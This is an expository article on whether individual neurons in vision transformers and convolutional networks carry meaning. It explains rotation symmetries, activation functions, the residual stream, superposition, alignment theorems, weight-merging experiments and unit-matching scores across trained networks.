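# Do individual neurons carry meaning in transformers? Evidence from vision transformers and convolutional networks

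## What it means for an axis to be privileged

An artificial neural network processes an image or a sentence in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, one for each of its units (also called neurons), called the layer's activation vector for that input. Some researchers study what makes a single unit's number rise and fall. Others treat the whole vector as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and study where the points for different inputs lie relative to one another.

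The units provide a coordinate system for the cloud of points, with one axis for each unit. Researchers call these the native axes or the native basis. Any rotated set of axes locates the same points just as exactly. The native axes are privileged if they stand out from rotated ones in some way. They can stand out in several ways, and authors who seem to disagree about privileged axes sometimes have different ways in mind.

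### A layer with two units

Suppose a layer has only two units, one tracking how much curve a picture contains and the other how much fur. A picture of a bent pipe might give the vector (3, 0) and a picture of a rug (0, 4), which are 5 apart. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are (curve + fur)/√2 and (fur − curve)/√2, so the pipe is at (2.12, −2.12) and the rug at (2.83, 2.83). They are still 5 apart, and the distance between every other pair of pictures is also unchanged.

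The rotation changes what each axis measures. Before it, each unit correlated perfectly with its own feature and not at all with the other. Afterwards, each axis mixes the two. If curve and fur vary independently and with equal variance, each new axis has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each feature, ignoring sign. The correlation is smaller in wider layers. A randomly rotated axis in a layer of *d* units typically has a correlation of about 1/√*d* with any one feature, which is about 0.04 for 768 units, a common width.

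The network itself may not depend on its axes. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) gives the simplest case, a two-layer network with no nonlinearity between the layers, which computes f(x) = W₂W₁x from weight matrices W₁ and W₂. Multiplying the first layer by any rotation O and the second by O⁻¹ gives W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, which equals W₂W₁x for every input. The rotation changes what the middle layer's units measure without changing the output, so if one of those units responded to curves, that would be a coincidence.

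Practical networks put a nonlinear function between layers, and it usually acts on one coordinate at a time. The ReLU, a very common one, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. On the native axes, it turns (2, −1) into (2, 0). Rotating the same vector 45 degrees clockwise, applying the ReLU, and rotating back gives (0.5, 0.5). The next layer would receive different information, so a ReLU ties the computation to a particular set of axes.

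### Where the units sit in the two architectures

A convolutional network has such a function at nearly every step. Each layer slides a set of small filters across the image or the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a map of responses called a channel, and because the filter is the same at every position, researchers count the whole channel as one unit. A ReLU then acts on each value. The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 256 channels, so its output has an activation vector with 256 entries at each position.

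The transformer came to vision from language processing. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut an image into square patches, flattened each patch into a list of pixel values and used a learned linear projection to turn each list into a fixed-length vector, called a patch token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, yields 196 patch tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues then added a class token, or CLS token, to the sequence. It corresponds to no patch, and the network uses its final vector to classify the image. They also added a learned position vector to each token, because the patch tokens would otherwise carry no information about where their patches were in the image.

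Every token then passes through a series of identical blocks (12 in the model that they call ViT-Base). If *z* is a token's current vector, a block performs two additions:

z′ = z + attention(norm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(norm(z′))

The normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size. Attention moves information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes how much each token draws on every other and passes along the weighted mixture. The MLP, or feed-forward part, processes each token separately. It expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden units, applies the GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU, to each hidden unit, and maps the result back to 768 numbers.

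Each part only adds its output to the running vector, so this vector, called the residual stream, persists from the first block to the last. In *Do Vision Transformers See like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) found that these additive connections carry features strongly from lower to higher layers, and that vision transformers have more uniform representations across their depth than convolutional networks. No GELU acts directly on the residual stream. The attention and MLP parts read from it and write to it through matrices, which could absorb a rotation just as W₂ does in the two-layer example, apart from a small complication in the normalisation.

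"The axes" of a vision network can therefore mean quite different things, depending on where one looks.

| Place | What one unit is | Number in an example | What acts on it separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional channel | The responses of one filter | 256 in AlexNet's fifth layer | ReLU |
| Residual coordinate, in a patch token or the CLS token | One entry of the running vector | 768 in ViT-Base | Only the normalisation's scale and offset |
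| MLP hidden unit | One entry of the expanded vector | 3,072 per block in ViT-Base | GELU |
| Attention head | A group of 64 coordinates | 12 per block in ViT-Base | The head's own attention weights |

Attention heads don't fit neatly into the table, because each head contains several axes. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) treat the whole head as the unit that can match between two transformers, while some changes of coordinates inside a head don't affect what it computes. They also use this account of the transformer to explain why a 2025 comparison found shared axes in convolutional networks but none in vision transformers. They attribute the result to the comparison having tested the residual stream.

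### Four senses of "privileged"

Axes can be privileged by architecture, meaning that something in the network's design, typically an activation function, treats the native axes differently from others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word in this sense. It counts convolutional units and the MLP units of transformers as privileged, but not word embeddings or the residual stream. It also reserves the word "neuron" for privileged units, though other authors apply it to any coordinate. One can tell whether axes are privileged in this sense by examining the architecture, without training the network.

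The remaining senses of "privileged" apply only to a trained network. Its native axes may have unusual statistics. For instance, a few coordinates may take far larger values than the rest, a difference that a random rotation would smooth out.

An axis may also be privileged in the sense that it recurs across networks. If two networks start from different random weights and end up with units that match one to one, their native axes cannot be arbitrary, since two arbitrary sets of axes would not be expected to match. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) calls this possibility the convergent basis hypothesis and contrasts it with an arbitrary basis hypothesis. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes privileged axes in the cortex as particular tunings that recur consistently across participants, even though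 other tunings would give the same information and the same geometry.

Finally, an axis can be privileged by its content, meaning that the unit responds to something a person can recognise, such as a dog's snout or, in a language model, the difference between singular and plural.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, insist on keeping recurrence and content apart, but they use one procedure to test for both. They match the units to a target, which may be another network's units or a list of labelled features, and record the correlation. Then they rotate the representation at random and match again. If the score stays the same, the native axes are arbitrary with respect to that target. If the native axes score as well as the best rotation that an optimiser can find, they are fully canonical. Anything in between counts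 as partially canonical, so the answer is a matter of degree.

Each of these properties can occur without the others. The residual stream is the standard example of unusual statistics without an architectural cause. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, note that certain residual coordinates in large language models reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate, although nearly everything in the design suggests that residual coordinates should be interchangeable. A coordinate can also have unusual statistics without carrying meaning. If it had the same huge value for every image, it would stand out in any histogram but give no information about the image.

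In Brown and colleagues' experiments, the axes inside a network mattered but did not recur exactly across training runs. They took a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 92 per cent accuracy, applied a random rotation to a layer just before its nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the layers after it. They repeated this layer by layer. Retraining could not undo the damage, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had random, untrained weights, so the network could not have used just any axes. Yet when they trained pairs of networks from different random starts and paired off their units, the match was far from perfect, and making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed it.

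That result can be true of the same networks as the finding in *Soft Matching Distance* that convolutional networks with different starting weights, and even different architectures or training sets, converge on similar axes. The two findings differ mostly because they use different standards. Brown and colleagues tested whether networks reach an identical basis, and found that they do not. *Soft Matching Distance* tested whether the bases of two networks are more alike than chance would make them, and acknowledged that they were "obviously not identical". The weaker claim is enough to show that the axes are not arbitrary, but not to predict that a particular unit in one network will appear in another.

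A unit could recur across networks without responding to anything people recognise, though this is hard to document. For example, every network trained on photographs might have a unit for a texture statistic that no language has a word for. Elhage and colleagues similarly suggest that AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, might rely on chemical structures that people do not yet understand. Conversely, a unit could respond cleanly to dog snouts in one network while a second, equally accurate network spreads the same information over fifty units.

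### Polysemantic units and superposition

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one thing. For example, one unit in Inception v1, an image classifier from Google, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such units seem like strong evidence that single units have no particular meaning.

The argument is weaker than it seems because, as de Varda and colleagues point out, a unit should be compared with a random direction, not with a perfectly clean unit. The two-unit layer obscures the difference between these comparisons, because a rotated axis that mixes both features is already as mixed as an axis can be. In a wide layer the difference is large. Suppose a layer has 768 units and 768 independent features of equal variance, and one unit blends ten of the features equally. That unit correlates 0.32 with each of the ten. A random axis typically correlates 0.04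 with a given feature, and the best of 768 random axes would reach only about 0.12. The unit would have to blend nearly seventy features before its correlation with each fell to that level. A highly polysemantic unit can therefore still carry much more information about certain features than a random direction does.

Why networks have polysemantic units is less certain. The best-known proposal is superposition: a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. ("Feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues lean towards a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit, and concede that this is slightly circular.) A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially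 with *n*. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a small network that had to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each active feature also registers at 31 per cent strength along its neighbours. This interference is tolerable because rare features seldom occur together and the ReLU removes any negative interference.

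Superposition makes polysemantic units unavoidable because there are more features than units. But units can also be polysemantic without superposition. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* makes this distinction in its title. After the 45-degree turn, both axes of the curve-and-fur layer are polysemantic, even though the layer holds only two features in two dimensions and their directions are orthogonal. A different choice of axes would give each feature its own axis. If there is superposition, no rotation can do this for every feature.

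### What depends on the answer

A common way to interpret a unit is to collect the images that activate it most and look for what they share. If the native axes are arbitrary, a collection that shows only dogs is not evidence that the unit itself is special, because a random direction through the same layer would produce an equally consistent collection. According to the same essay, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that the units of vision networks were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. By contrast, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) found that randomly rotating AlexNet's fifth layer significantly reduced the number of recognisable concepts that its axes detected. Where axes are arbitrary, researchers have to find meaningful directions in another way, for example by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman",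 or by training a sparse autoencoder.

Some methods for comparing networks cannot detect privileged axes. Representational similarity analysis, a standard tool for comparing networks with brains, tabulates the distances between the activation vectors for all pairs of inputs in each system, then compares the tables. Rotation does not change Euclidean distances, so a layer and its rotated copy get identical scores. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, list several other popular neuroscience methods that also analyse geometry and disregard what individual neurons respond to. If two systems agree unit by unit, these methods will miss that part of the agreement.

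Yamins and Nayebi think the choice of method matters less than this suggests. They argue that if two networks solve a sufficiently hard task without spare units, and a linear map relates their representations in successive layers, then their individual units must also match. A loose measure of similarity would then imply a strict one. The argument relies on a nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately, so by their own analysis it does not apply to the coordinates of the residual stream, where two transformers can have closely matching geometry without sharing any axes.

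## What each architecture predicts

One can test on paper whether an architecture privileges its native axes at a given point in the network by rotating the activation vectors there and checking whether changes to the neighbouring weights can restore the original output for every input. If the weights can undo any rotation, the design does not distinguish the native axes at that point. If they can undo only a reordering of the units, the architecture privileges those axes.

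A rotation here means any matrix O with OᵀO = I. That includes reflections, and also permutations, which only reorder the units.

### Activation functions

The ReLU is the easiest case because its outputs are never negative. If a rotation O maps one network's ReLU outputs to another's, and the first network's outputs fill the whole non-negative region, then O must map every non-negative vector to a non-negative vector. The only rotations that do this are permutations.

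O maps the vector with 1 in position *j* and 0 everywhere else to the *j*th column of O, so every entry of O is non-negative. The columns of a rotation matrix are also at right angles, so the entry-by-entry products of any two columns add up to zero. Non-negative numbers add up to zero only if they are all zero, so no row can have positive entries in two columns. Each of the *n* columns needs a positive entry and there are only *n* rows, so each column has exactly one. Since each column has length 1, that entry is 1, and O is a permutation.

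In two dimensions, a rotation by an angle θ sends (1, 0) to (cos θ, sin θ) and (0, 1) to (−sin θ, cos θ). Both results have non-negative entries only when sin θ is zero and cos θ is positive, and that rotation leaves every vector where it was. The only reflection that keeps the entries non-negative is the one that swaps the two axes.

The proof depends on vectors in which only one unit is active, and a real layer may never produce such a vector. If two units are always active together and neither is ever more than about 1.7 times as strong as the other, every activation vector lies between 30 and 60 degrees from the first axis. Rotating the whole set by up to 30 degrees in either direction then produces no negative numbers.

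The proof also doesn't cover the GELU, whose outputs dip to about −0.17. A different argument covers both functions by looking at the computation instead of the sign of the outputs. Let φ be the activation function. If φ(Ox) = Oφ(x) for every x, the next matrix can undo the rotation by applying Oᵀ. Now let x have the number *t* in position *j* and zeros elsewhere, and write *a* for the entry of O in row *i* and column *j*. Coordinate *i* of the condition is then

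φ(*at*) = *a*φ(*t*).

The GELU is *t*Φ(*t*), where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *t*. The condition becomes *at*Φ(*at*) = *at*Φ(*t*), which holds for every *t* only if *a* is 0 or 1. A rotation matrix made of zeros and ones is a permutation. For the ReLU, the condition holds exactly when *a* is non-negative, and the right-angle argument above then leaves only permutations.

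The GELU ties a layer to its axes at least as tightly as the ReLU does, and in one respect more tightly. Doubling a ReLU unit's input and halving its outgoing weights leaves the layer's output unchanged, but the same isn't true of a GELU unit. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, also rank the GELU as more restrictive. They allow GELU units only to be permuted, whereas a ReLU unit can also be split into two units that each take a share of its input, because ReLU(x) = ReLU(αx) + ReLU((1 − α)x) for any α between 0 and 1.

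The choice of activation function therefore cannot by itself explain why Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, found shared axes in convolutional networks but not in vision transformers. Transformers can also use ReLUs instead of GELUs. When Jha and Reagen (2024), in *AERO*, trained the language model GPT-2 from scratch on computer code with ReLUs in its MLPs, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was only about 2.5 per cent higher than with GELUs. Someone could train vision transformers with ReLUs and repeat the matching test. If the analysis of the residual stream below is right, the swap should make no difference to the residual coordinates.

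### The residual stream

We can apply one rotation O throughout a trained transformer. We multiply everything that enters the residual stream by O: the patch projection, the position vectors, the CLS token, and the output matrix and bias of every attention and MLP block. We then multiply every matrix that takes its input from the stream, including the final classifier, by Oᵀ on the right.

A token that started as *x* now starts as O*x*. Ignoring normalisation for now, the first attention part applies its changed matrix WOᵀ to this vector and gets WOᵀO*x* = W*x*, as before. The rest of its computation is unchanged until its output *v*, which now enters the stream as O*v*. The sum is O*x* + O*v* = O(*x* + *v*), the old running vector rotated by O. The same happens in every later part, and the classifier's Oᵀ removes the rotation at the end. The network's answer for each image is unchanged,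 although each residual coordinate may now mix all the original ones. O has to be the same in every block because the additions combine old and new vectors coordinate by coordinate.

Normalisation complicates this slightly. RMSNorm, a common type, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Rotating a vector doesn't change its size, so the divisor stays the same. The gains do depend on the axes, but one can fold them into the next matrix before rotating, by multiplying each of its columns by the matching gain and then setting the gains to 1.

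Vision transformers usually use LayerNorm, which, unlike RMSNorm, subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a learned offset. The offset can go into the next layer's bias. Subtracting the mean removes the component along (1, 1, …, 1), which makes this direction special, but it makes the same angle with every axis, so no single axis is special. Theus and colleagues remove even this exception by noting that if every layer that reads from the stream discards the mean, the matrices that write to the stream can leave it out. LayerNorm then does the same as RMSNorm, and any rotation is possible.

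ViT-Base has 768 residual coordinates, so the possible rotations form a continuous family with 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 degrees of freedom. Yamins and Nayebi prove the consequence for matching studies in an idealised setting that allows any invertible change of coordinates. If no residual coordinate is a linear combination of the others on the task's inputs, almost every such change gives a second network in which no coordinate is proportional to any coordinate of the first. A linear map still relates the two residual streams perfectly.

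Training could still favour some residual axes over others, since common optimisers adjust each weight separately.

### Inside the MLP and the attention heads

The same rotation does not work for the MLP hidden units. It would change W₂φ(W₁*x*) into W₂Oᵀφ(OW₁*x*), which puts φ between O and Oᵀ. As shown above, O and Oᵀ then cancel for every input only if O is a permutation, which reorders the 3,072 hidden units without mixing them.

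Attention heads allow more freedom, because no function acts separately on the coordinates inside a head. A head computes a query vector *q* and a key vector *k* for each token, and the product *q*·*k* determines how much one token draws on another. If we rotate all queries and keys by the same rotation R, every product stays the same, since (R*q*)·(R*k*) = *q*·*k*. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) derives this freedom and a second one in how a head passes information on. The head turns each token into a value vector, averages these vectors using the attention weights, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. If we rotate all value vectors, their weighted average rotates with them, and we can change the output matrix to undo the rotation. Each head can have its own pair of rotations.

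The softmax, which turns the products into attention weights, is nonlinear, but it compares tokens with one another and never acts on a single query or key coordinate. Changes other than rotations, such as doubling every query and halving every key, also have no effect. Yamins and Nayebi show that any invertible change to the queries works if the keys receive the compensating one. It therefore makes no sense to look for the same query coordinate in two networks. One can compare only what these changes do not affect, such as which tokens a head attends to and what it adds to the residual stream.

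### Convolutional networks differ too

A convolutional network may also carry a running vector from block to block. Whether that vector's channels are privileged depends on the operations the network applies to them before a matrix mixes them.

| Network | What acts on the running vector first | Channels privileged by architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet | A ReLU, directly after each addition | Yes |
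| Pre-activation ResNet | Normalisation of each channel, then a ReLU | Yes |
| ConvNeXt | A separate spatial filter for each channel | Yes, where the filters differ |
| Vision transformer | LayerNorm, then a matrix that mixes all coordinates | No |

In the original ResNet, a block computes ReLU(*x* + F(*x*)), where F stands for the block's convolutions. The running vector itself goes through a ReLU in every block, so its channels are as privileged as those of any other ReLU layer. VGG has no running vector and applies a ReLU after every convolution, so its channels are privileged too. Kapoor and colleagues compared two ResNets and two VGG networks, all of which should have privileged channels.

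The pre-activation ResNet looks more like a transformer because it adds F(*x*) to *x* and applies nothing to the sum, so the running vector can pass through the whole stage without an activation function. But F normalises each channel and applies a ReLU before convolving. Since no matrix is applied to the running vector before the ReLU, there is no matrix that could include the Oᵀ needed to undo a rotation.

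ConvNeXt, a convolutional design modelled partly on transformers, has no activation function in that position. Its GELU comes later, in the wide middle layer of each block, just as in a transformer's MLP. The first step of each block is instead a depthwise convolution, which slides a separate 7-by-7 filter over each channel without combining channels. This operation is linear, yet it still privileges the channels. Suppose that two channels have filters *k*₁ and *k*₂. After a 45-degree rotation of the channels, the same computation requires the first new channel to receive

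½(*k*₁ + *k*₂) applied to itself, plus ½(*k*₂ − *k*₁) applied to the other new channel.

A depthwise convolution cannot produce the second term. That term is zero if the two filters are identical and small if they are nearly identical. A group of channels with very similar filters could therefore rotate among themselves with little effect on the layer's output, so one would have to inspect a trained ConvNeXt to find out how strongly its filters fix the axes.

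ConvNeXt is a useful test case because it has the GELU and LayerNorm of a transformer, but its running vector has privileged axes by design. If the activation function explains the difference between architectures, ConvNeXt's channels should match across training runs as poorly as a vision transformer's residual coordinates. The symmetry account predicts that they will match better.

### When matching geometry implies matching units

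Symmetry shows where two networks can differ by a rotation. Even where they can't, their units may not match, since two networks could solve the same task with entirely different units. Yamins and Nayebi give conditions under which the units must match.

Weak and strong alignment are both defined using each unit's value just before the activation function. Two networks A and B are weakly aligned at a layer if one fixed linear map, plus an offset, turns A's vector of these values into B's for every input without losing information. They are strongly aligned if each unit of A equals one unit of B, apart from a scale factor when the activation function is ReLU.

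The result applies only to units that have a nonlinear effect. A ReLU unit counts as used if its value before the ReLU is negative for some of the task's inputs and positive for others, and if the next layer gives it nonzero weight. A unit whose value is always negative contributes nothing, and one whose value is always positive has a linear effect that the rest of the layer could take over.

Let *d* be the number of units in A's layer, and let *m* be the smallest number of used units with which any network of this design can reach a given loss on the task. If A reaches that loss, and the two networks are exactly weakly aligned at this layer and the next, then at least a share *m*/*d* of A's units have a match in B. For example, if a task required 2,000 used units in an MLP with 3,072, at least about 65 per cent of the units would match. If it required only 300, the minimum would be about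 10 per cent. The actual share may be higher, because every used unit has a match under the theorem's conditions, even if the task didn't require it.

The proof relies on the kink in the ReLU. If the input varies smoothly so that one unit of A passes through zero while no other unit does, the next layer's response changes slope suddenly at that point. Weak alignment at the next layer means that a linear map turns A's response into B's, and a linear map that loses no information can neither remove nor create a kink. B's response must therefore have a kink at the same point. B's kinks occur only where one of its own units passes through zero, so some unit of B is zero exactly where A's unit is zero, and two linear functions with the same zeros are multiples of each other.

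A two-unit example shows how a rotation violates this. A's units take the values *z*₁ and *z*₂, and B's are the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and (*z*₂ − *z*₁)/√2. As (*z*₁, *z*₂) moves in a straight line from (2, −1) to (2, 1), A's second unit passes through zero halfway, so its next layer can have a kink there. B's first unit stays positive throughout and its second stays negative, so B's response is a straight line. A linear map aligns the two layers perfectly before the ReLU, but no linear map of the required kind can align them after it.

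Softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU, has no kinks, so Yamins and Nayebi use the curvature that each unit produces instead. They have full proofs only for the ReLU and softplus, so the theorem does not yet cover a standard vision transformer, which uses the GELU. They expect the argument for adjacent layers to carry over to the GELU, and they sketch an extension to convolutional networks that treats each channel at each image position as a separate axis.

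#### How much the theorem assumes

Trained networks are never exactly weakly aligned. Yamins and Nayebi therefore also prove an approximate version, in which the guaranteed share of closely matched units is

*m*/*d* − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²*d*).

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the errors of the linear maps at the two layers, and ‖W‖ measures the size of B's next weight matrix. The constant κ depends on the set of networks being compared and on how close the match must be. In the example with 2,000 required units, the guarantee drops to zero once the combined error ‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂ reaches about 45 times κ. Nobody has calculated κ for a real network, so we cannot tell whether trained networks are near that limit.

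No one has measured *m* either. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that *m*/*d* is often moderate or high, partly because larger models keep improving when they also get more data and computing power. This is weak evidence, since a whole model's improvement doesn't show how many units any particular layer needs. They suggest measuring *m* more directly, such as by removing units step by step or retraining with narrower layers.

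They also try to explain why two networks would be weakly aligned. They prove that, under stricter conditions, agreement at the final layer guarantees agreement at the layer before it, and so on back through the network, a process they call zippering. One condition is minimality, which excludes redundant units such as duplicates. Exceptions exist, but they occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. Training does not sample that space uniformly, however, so the proof does not rule out that trained networks are among the exceptions.

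Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison of AlexNet-like networks trained from different random starts. A linear map between the networks fit well when applied before each activation function and considerably worse when applied after it. This is expected if many units switch on and off depending on the input. If most units were always on or always off, the activation function would do little to worsen the fit.

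#### The theorem in a transformer

Within a transformer, Yamins and Nayebi derive matching for MLP hidden units and whole attention heads, under assumptions like those above. The share of heads guaranteed to match is the number the task requires divided by the number in the block. For heads, they must also assume that no head in one network corresponds to several in the other. Such splitting is possible in principle because, as Theus and colleagues point out, two heads with the same attention pattern can each contribute part of what a single head would.

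For the residual stream, Yamins and Nayebi derive only weak alignment, and even that can fail in special cases. They construct two small residual layers whose outputs agree exactly, although no linear map relates their inputs. This is possible because LayerNorm discards the component along (1, 1, …, 1), and the difference lies in that component. They argue that such cancellations require finely tuned weights.

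The theory therefore predicts that vision transformers trained from different random starts will share many of their MLP hidden units, even if a matching test on residual or CLS-token coordinates finds no matches. Yamins and Nayebi leave comparing this prediction with measurements to future work.

### Merging transformers

Experiments on merging networks offer a practical check. When two networks of the same design learn the same task from different random starts, averaging their weights usually produces a network that performs badly, because unit 5 in one doesn't correspond to unit 5 in the other. But averaging may work after a change of coordinates in the second network, if one exists that aligns it with the first and leaves its function intact.

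Theus and colleagues tried this with small vision transformers, which had six blocks, 256 residual coordinates and 512 hidden units per MLP, and with small versions of GPT-2. They moved in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and recorded the loss barrier, the largest amount by which the loss along this path exceeds a straight line between the two networks' losses. A barrier of zero means that the loss never rises above that line.

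Their most successful method used gradient descent to adjust the coordinate changes so that mixtures of the two networks performed well. They permuted the MLP hidden units and the attention heads, and applied a single rotation to the residual stream. For comparison, they repeated the procedure but permuted the residual stream instead of rotating it. They also tried choosing the coordinate changes, including the rotation, from the weights alone.

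| Change to the second network | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Learned, residual stream permuted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| From the weights alone, residual stream rotated | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Algebraically, two transformers could differ by a rotation of the residual stream, and these results suggest that trained ones do, at least roughly. If two vision transformers had the same residual axes in a different order, a permutation should have been enough to align them, but it left a clear barrier on both image datasets.

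The comparison somewhat favors rotations, though. A rotation of 256 coordinates has 32,640 degrees of freedom, and gradient descent handles it more easily than a permutation, which can only jump from one ordering to another. Some advantage for rotations would therefore be unsurprising even if the residual axes partly matched. The rotation chosen from the weights alone does no better than the learned permutation on CIFAR-100 or GPT-2, so finely adjusting the rotation matters as well as using a rotation instead of a permutation.

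Theus and colleagues also found that the angles of the rotation they obtained from the weights alone are spread almost evenly around the circle, and they interpret this as a sign that the rotation is largely arbitrary. The angles can't establish this by themselves, because a random permutation of 256 coordinates would also have angles spread around the circle, so the barriers in the table are better evidence.

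Another experiment shows that the number of residual coordinates means little. Theus and colleagues expanded a vision transformer from 256 residual coordinates to 512 by spreading its residual stream over more axes, which left its function unchanged. They then looked for a path between this expanded network and one trained with 512 coordinates from the start. The loss rose near the expanded network, but closer to the other network they found mixtures of the two with no loss barrier.

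The merging results are also evidence about the MLP hidden units. Theus and colleagues only reordered these units, never rotating them, and the barrier between the vision transformers still fell to zero. The orderings they found from the weights alone hardly changed when they then optimised for the loss. This fits the prediction that hidden units match one to one, but a zero barrier measures this only indirectly. These MLPs had 512 hidden units for a fairly easy image task, and if many of the units were dispensable, the averaged network could have worked well even with many poorly matched pairs.

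## Rotating one network and rematching its units

To test the match between units directly, Kapoor and colleagues trained pairs of networks of the same design from different random seeds. They showed both networks in a pair the same images and measured how closely one network's activations could reproduce the other's under increasingly strict rules. Then they rotated one network's axes at random and measured again.

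### Three scores from one minimisation

Call the networks A and B. Let X_A and X_B hold the activations of the same layer in each, with one row per unit and one column per image. Every score starts with the matrix M that minimises

‖X_B − M X_A‖²,

which is the total squared difference between B's activations and A's transformed ones. The score is the correlation between X_B and M X_A. The scores differ only in which matrices they allow.

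The linear score allows any matrix M, so a weighted sum of all of A's units can be used to predict each unit of B. The Procrustes score allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve the distances between A's activation vectors. The permutation score allows only reorderings, so each row and column of M contains a single 1, which pairs every unit of B with exactly one unit of A.

Each stricter rule allows only some of the matrices that the looser one allows, so it can never fit the images used to choose M better than the looser rule does. It could fit new images better, because a more flexible map also fits chance patterns in the sample. Kapoor and colleagues therefore averaged every score over five rounds of cross-validation.

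To see how the scores can differ from each other, let A be the curve-and-fur layer from the first section, with independent features of equal variance. The table gives the scores for three possible versions of B.

| B's two units | Linear | Procrustes | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur; curve | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (curve + fur)/√2; (fur − curve)/√2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| curve; (curve + fur)/√2 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

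In the last row, B's units are correlated with each other and A's are not, so no rotation of A can match B exactly. The best rotation puts each of A's axes 22.5 degrees from one of B's, which gives a correlation of 0.92. The permutation score is still higher than in the row above because one of A's units has an exact counterpart in B. One pair of networks can therefore have more similar units than another pair even though its overall geometry is less similar.

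A layer of 512 units has 512! possible pairings, but a standard assignment algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. Reordering units doesn't change the length of a vector, so minimising the squared difference amounts to maximising the summed products of paired activations. Units with large activations therefore have more influence on the pairing. To see whether a few such units were inflating the scores, Kapoor and colleagues kept the same maps but replaced the ordinary correlation with a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values. The results were almost identical.

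One-to-one pairing requires layers of equal width. For unequal widths, Kapoor and colleagues used the generalisation from *Soft Matching Distance*, which lets a unit divide its weight among several partners. If A has two units and B has three, each of A's units has a weight of 1/2 to distribute, and each of B's must receive a total of 1/3. One of A's units might give 1/3 to one partner and its remaining 1/6 to another. When the widths are equal, the soft-matching score equals the permutation score.

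For the rotation test, Kapoor and colleagues drew a rotation uniformly at random, applied it to one network's activations, and found the best pairing again. The rotation doesn't affect the linear and Procrustes scores, because M can undo it. It can lower the permutation score, and the rotation gap is the size of that drop.

The Procrustes score is also a ceiling, the score that unit matching would reach with the best possible rotation instead of a random one. De Varda and colleagues use a similar optimised rotation.

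### Convolutional networks

Kapoor and colleagues kept only the centre value of each channel's response map, which leaves one number per channel for each image. They trained their ResNets and VGG networks on either ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) or CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 categories).

In all these networks, agreement was highest in the early layers and fell with depth. The linear score was only slightly higher than the Procrustes score, so a rotation achieves most of the alignment that any linear map could. The permutation score was lower than both. The following table gives the lowest and highest permutation scores across the layers of each network, before and after the random rotation.

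| Network | Training images | Native axes | After rotation | Share of the native score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.202–0.721 | 0.154–0.581 | 9% to 67% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.225–0.791 | 0.143–0.739 | 3% to 64% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 0.288–0.746 | 0.181–0.599 | 18% to 45% |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | 0.292–0.799 | 0.171–0.562 | 30% to 47% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 0.247–0.752 | 0.215–0.689 | 6% to 34% |
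| ResNet50 | CIFAR-100 | 0.254–0.828 | 0.242–0.828 | −3.5% to 26% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 0.277–0.769 | 0.239–0.661 | 5% to 39% |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | 0.273–0.758 | 0.231–0.684 | 2% to 26% |

The last column gives the paper's percentages. Kapoor and colleagues report a difference of up to 201.84 per cent for ResNet18. They must have divided by the rotated score, since a positive score can't fall by more than 100 per cent without turning negative. In the layer with the largest difference, the native score was therefore about three times the rotated one. Given the ranges in the table, that layer must have scored at least 0.46 on its native axes and at most 0.24 after the rotation. Comparing only the ends of the ranges hides this large effect, because the lowest native score and the lowest rotated score may come from different layers.

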